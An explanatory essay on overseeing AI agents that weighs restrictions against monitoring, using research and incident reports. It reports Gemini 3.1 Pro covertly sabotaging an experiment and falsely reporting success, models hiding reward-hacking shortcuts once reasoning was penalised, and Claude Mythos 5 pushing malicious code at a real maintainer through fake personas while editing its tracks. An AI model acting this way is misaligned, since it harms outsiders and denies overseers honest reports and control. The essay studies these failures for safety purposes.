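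Restricting an AI agent is a form of capability denial. A developer can leave out a tool, withhold a password, cut off the internet, or require a person's approval for certain actions. It can also block an ability, as Anthropic does with safeguards against hacking in its publicly released Claude models. But the trend is towards fewer restrictions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that developers are giving agents more tools and more permission to make decisions on their own.

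### What each strategy costs

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve one. Approving them all would take about 83 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten people. If a monitor flagged 1 percent of the actions, reviewing those would take 50 minutes. If the company required approval only for the 2 percent that are hardest to undo, reviewing those would take 100 minutes. A company therefore has good reason to watch most actions and restrict a few.

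Monitoring works best when people can reverse what the agent did, as when a programmer restores an earlier version of the code. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Taking the post down would not have undone the damage, because people who had already read it would remember it.

Searching old records is slower still. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found a fourth case and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out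 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. At five minutes each, people would have needed more than 400 working years to read that many. The search found nothing else as serious, but the fourth case dated from January and Anthropic found it only in August, too late to stop it.

The downside of a restriction is harder to see, because nobody records the work an agent would have done with more access. A restriction can also remove the wrong permission. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project's leader stopped it from posting in a discussion channel but left it able to change the files the experiment used. Gemini secretly changed one of these files so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct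 questions.

Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took one covert action in 20 runs, and ten other models took none in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce such failures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. The leader had restricted the agent's ability to object openly but left it able to sabotage the work. Gemini needed to edit files to do its job, so a better restriction would have been to let the experiment load only files that a person had approved.

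### Agents that reason about being watched

Detection can influence an AI agent in two ways. The agent may consider the chance of getting caught when deciding whether to break a rule, as a tax evader might, or its developer may catch it breaking one and retrain it.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a case in which the prospect of detection restrained a model. The model was an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. In one test, its instructions were not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would notice if it did, reasoned that "they will see I executed code", and decided to obey.

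Reasoning of this kind became more common as OpenAI trained the model on difficult tasks. The researchers tested its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. During this training, the share of runs in which its reasoning raised the possibility of such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Later safety training did not reliably remove reasoning about graders and overseers. On an impossible programming task, the share of runs containing such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

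Such reasoning may explain how detection can influence an agent that has no money or freedom to lose. Training rewards a model for satisfying a grader, so the model may learn to work out what the grader can see and what it looks for. But a model that behaves well because it expects to be monitored may misbehave when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is watching.

It is hard to say how common this is in real use. In samples of OpenAI's traffic, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of the company's internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns. But a model may take monitoring into account without writing about it.

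### When training hides the evidence

Developers can change how a model behaves by retraining it, even if the model fears nothing, whereas a fine leaves an offender wanting the same things as before. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. If the grader marks down cheating, the model should cheat less.

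Penalties during training discourage cheating only if the grader penalises the cheating itself, rather than any mention of it in the model's reasoning. Suppose a solution that passes its tests earns 1 point, and the grader takes off 0.6 if the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that passes half the time earns 0.5 on average. A shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.4, and one that it doesn't mention earns 1. Training will then favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

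Google made roughly this mistake when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any product. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

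If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

This was one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in others. Google's accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026), uses the result to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who do the same can still read the reasoning to find misconduct, but they give up what looks like an easy way to train it out.

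Even a good result after training can be hard to interpret. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the early version of o3 misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs, mostly by falsifying a log, and the released version in only 0.7 percent. Reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which.

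### A hacking test on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious failure in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

The agents could not reach AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet or deceive people.

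In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets someone by corrupting software made by someone else. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, then created several fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get other people's AI coding assistants to run malicious code.

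AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, not a system designed to watch the agents. By then the attack had failed because the maintainer had refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance.

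Willison, a programmer and blogger, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI chose both because the test might otherwise underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. But AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it is now adding them to this kind of test, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

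A mistake in the task's instructions partly explains why agents broke the rules, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Why the truth about the target changed nothing

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. To test this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

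An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because it can read only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then ran the agent from that point 25 times for each number of additions.

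The extra information did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules.

Mythos 5's clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the character was planted, although many real programmers use such assistants. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the one route it had found must be allowed.

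Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours those that reach whatever conclusion lets them continue, but they say their evidence for this cause is indirect. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic similarly attributes its own incidents to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and poor operational security.

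The added information was about harm to somebody else and did not mention a monitor or a penalty, so the experiment shows little about whether the threat of detection would have deterred the model. A direct order worked much better than the facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent. The order might have worked better in the user's instructions, where such limits normally appear, but blocking the agent's access to the project would not have depended on its obedience.

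AISI then tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was more general. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
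| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 were both zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might get around them.

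### Good behaviour in a suspected test

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

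Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 1 percent when it does. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of evaluations, evaluators will measure

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%

If the agent suspects a test in only 1 percent of real work, it will misbehave in about 19.8 percent of real work, roughly four times the measured rate.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report direct evidence from earlier experiments that o3's awareness of an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved. But Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear effect of this kind in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario. It said the scenario might be a test in 12 of 20 runs, and it committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show an effect.

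A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. That can make its behaviour worse, because a simulated victim cannot suffer. In 89 percent of the 100-scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra said its tools were returning invented results. The results were invented, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though its attacks did break the rules of the exercise.

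It is dangerous to rely on an agent's uncertainty about which tasks are tests to make it behave well, as uncertainty about audits does for taxpayers, because the agent may mistake real work for a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated real people as part of an exercise. OpenAI also found that its models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of a sample of real internal work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

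### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models might act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The new rating described the situation as of mid-July.

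METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

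Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of the problems that Anthropic's report covers, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. The second is worrying because such pressure can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, as Google's accident shows.

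A model's limited ability protects people as capability denial does, by lowering s, the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. But nobody is withholding the ability, so the protection disappears as developers build better models. Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

Monitors miss some misconduct, and this matters more as agents become more capable. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and attempt something seriously harmful in one of every thousand. If only one attempt in a thousand would succeed without a monitor, and monitors stop 90 percent of attempts in time, the expected number of successes is

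1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1

If more capable agents succeeded half the time, the same monitors would let through 50 successful attempts. To bring that number back to 0.1, the monitors would have to stop 99.98 percent of attempts. Better alignment training could reduce the number of attempts instead, and tighter permissions could keep the chance of success low.

A developer also has to notice when an AI agent's limited ability no longer provides enough protection. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the company could keep rating the risk as low after it had risen.
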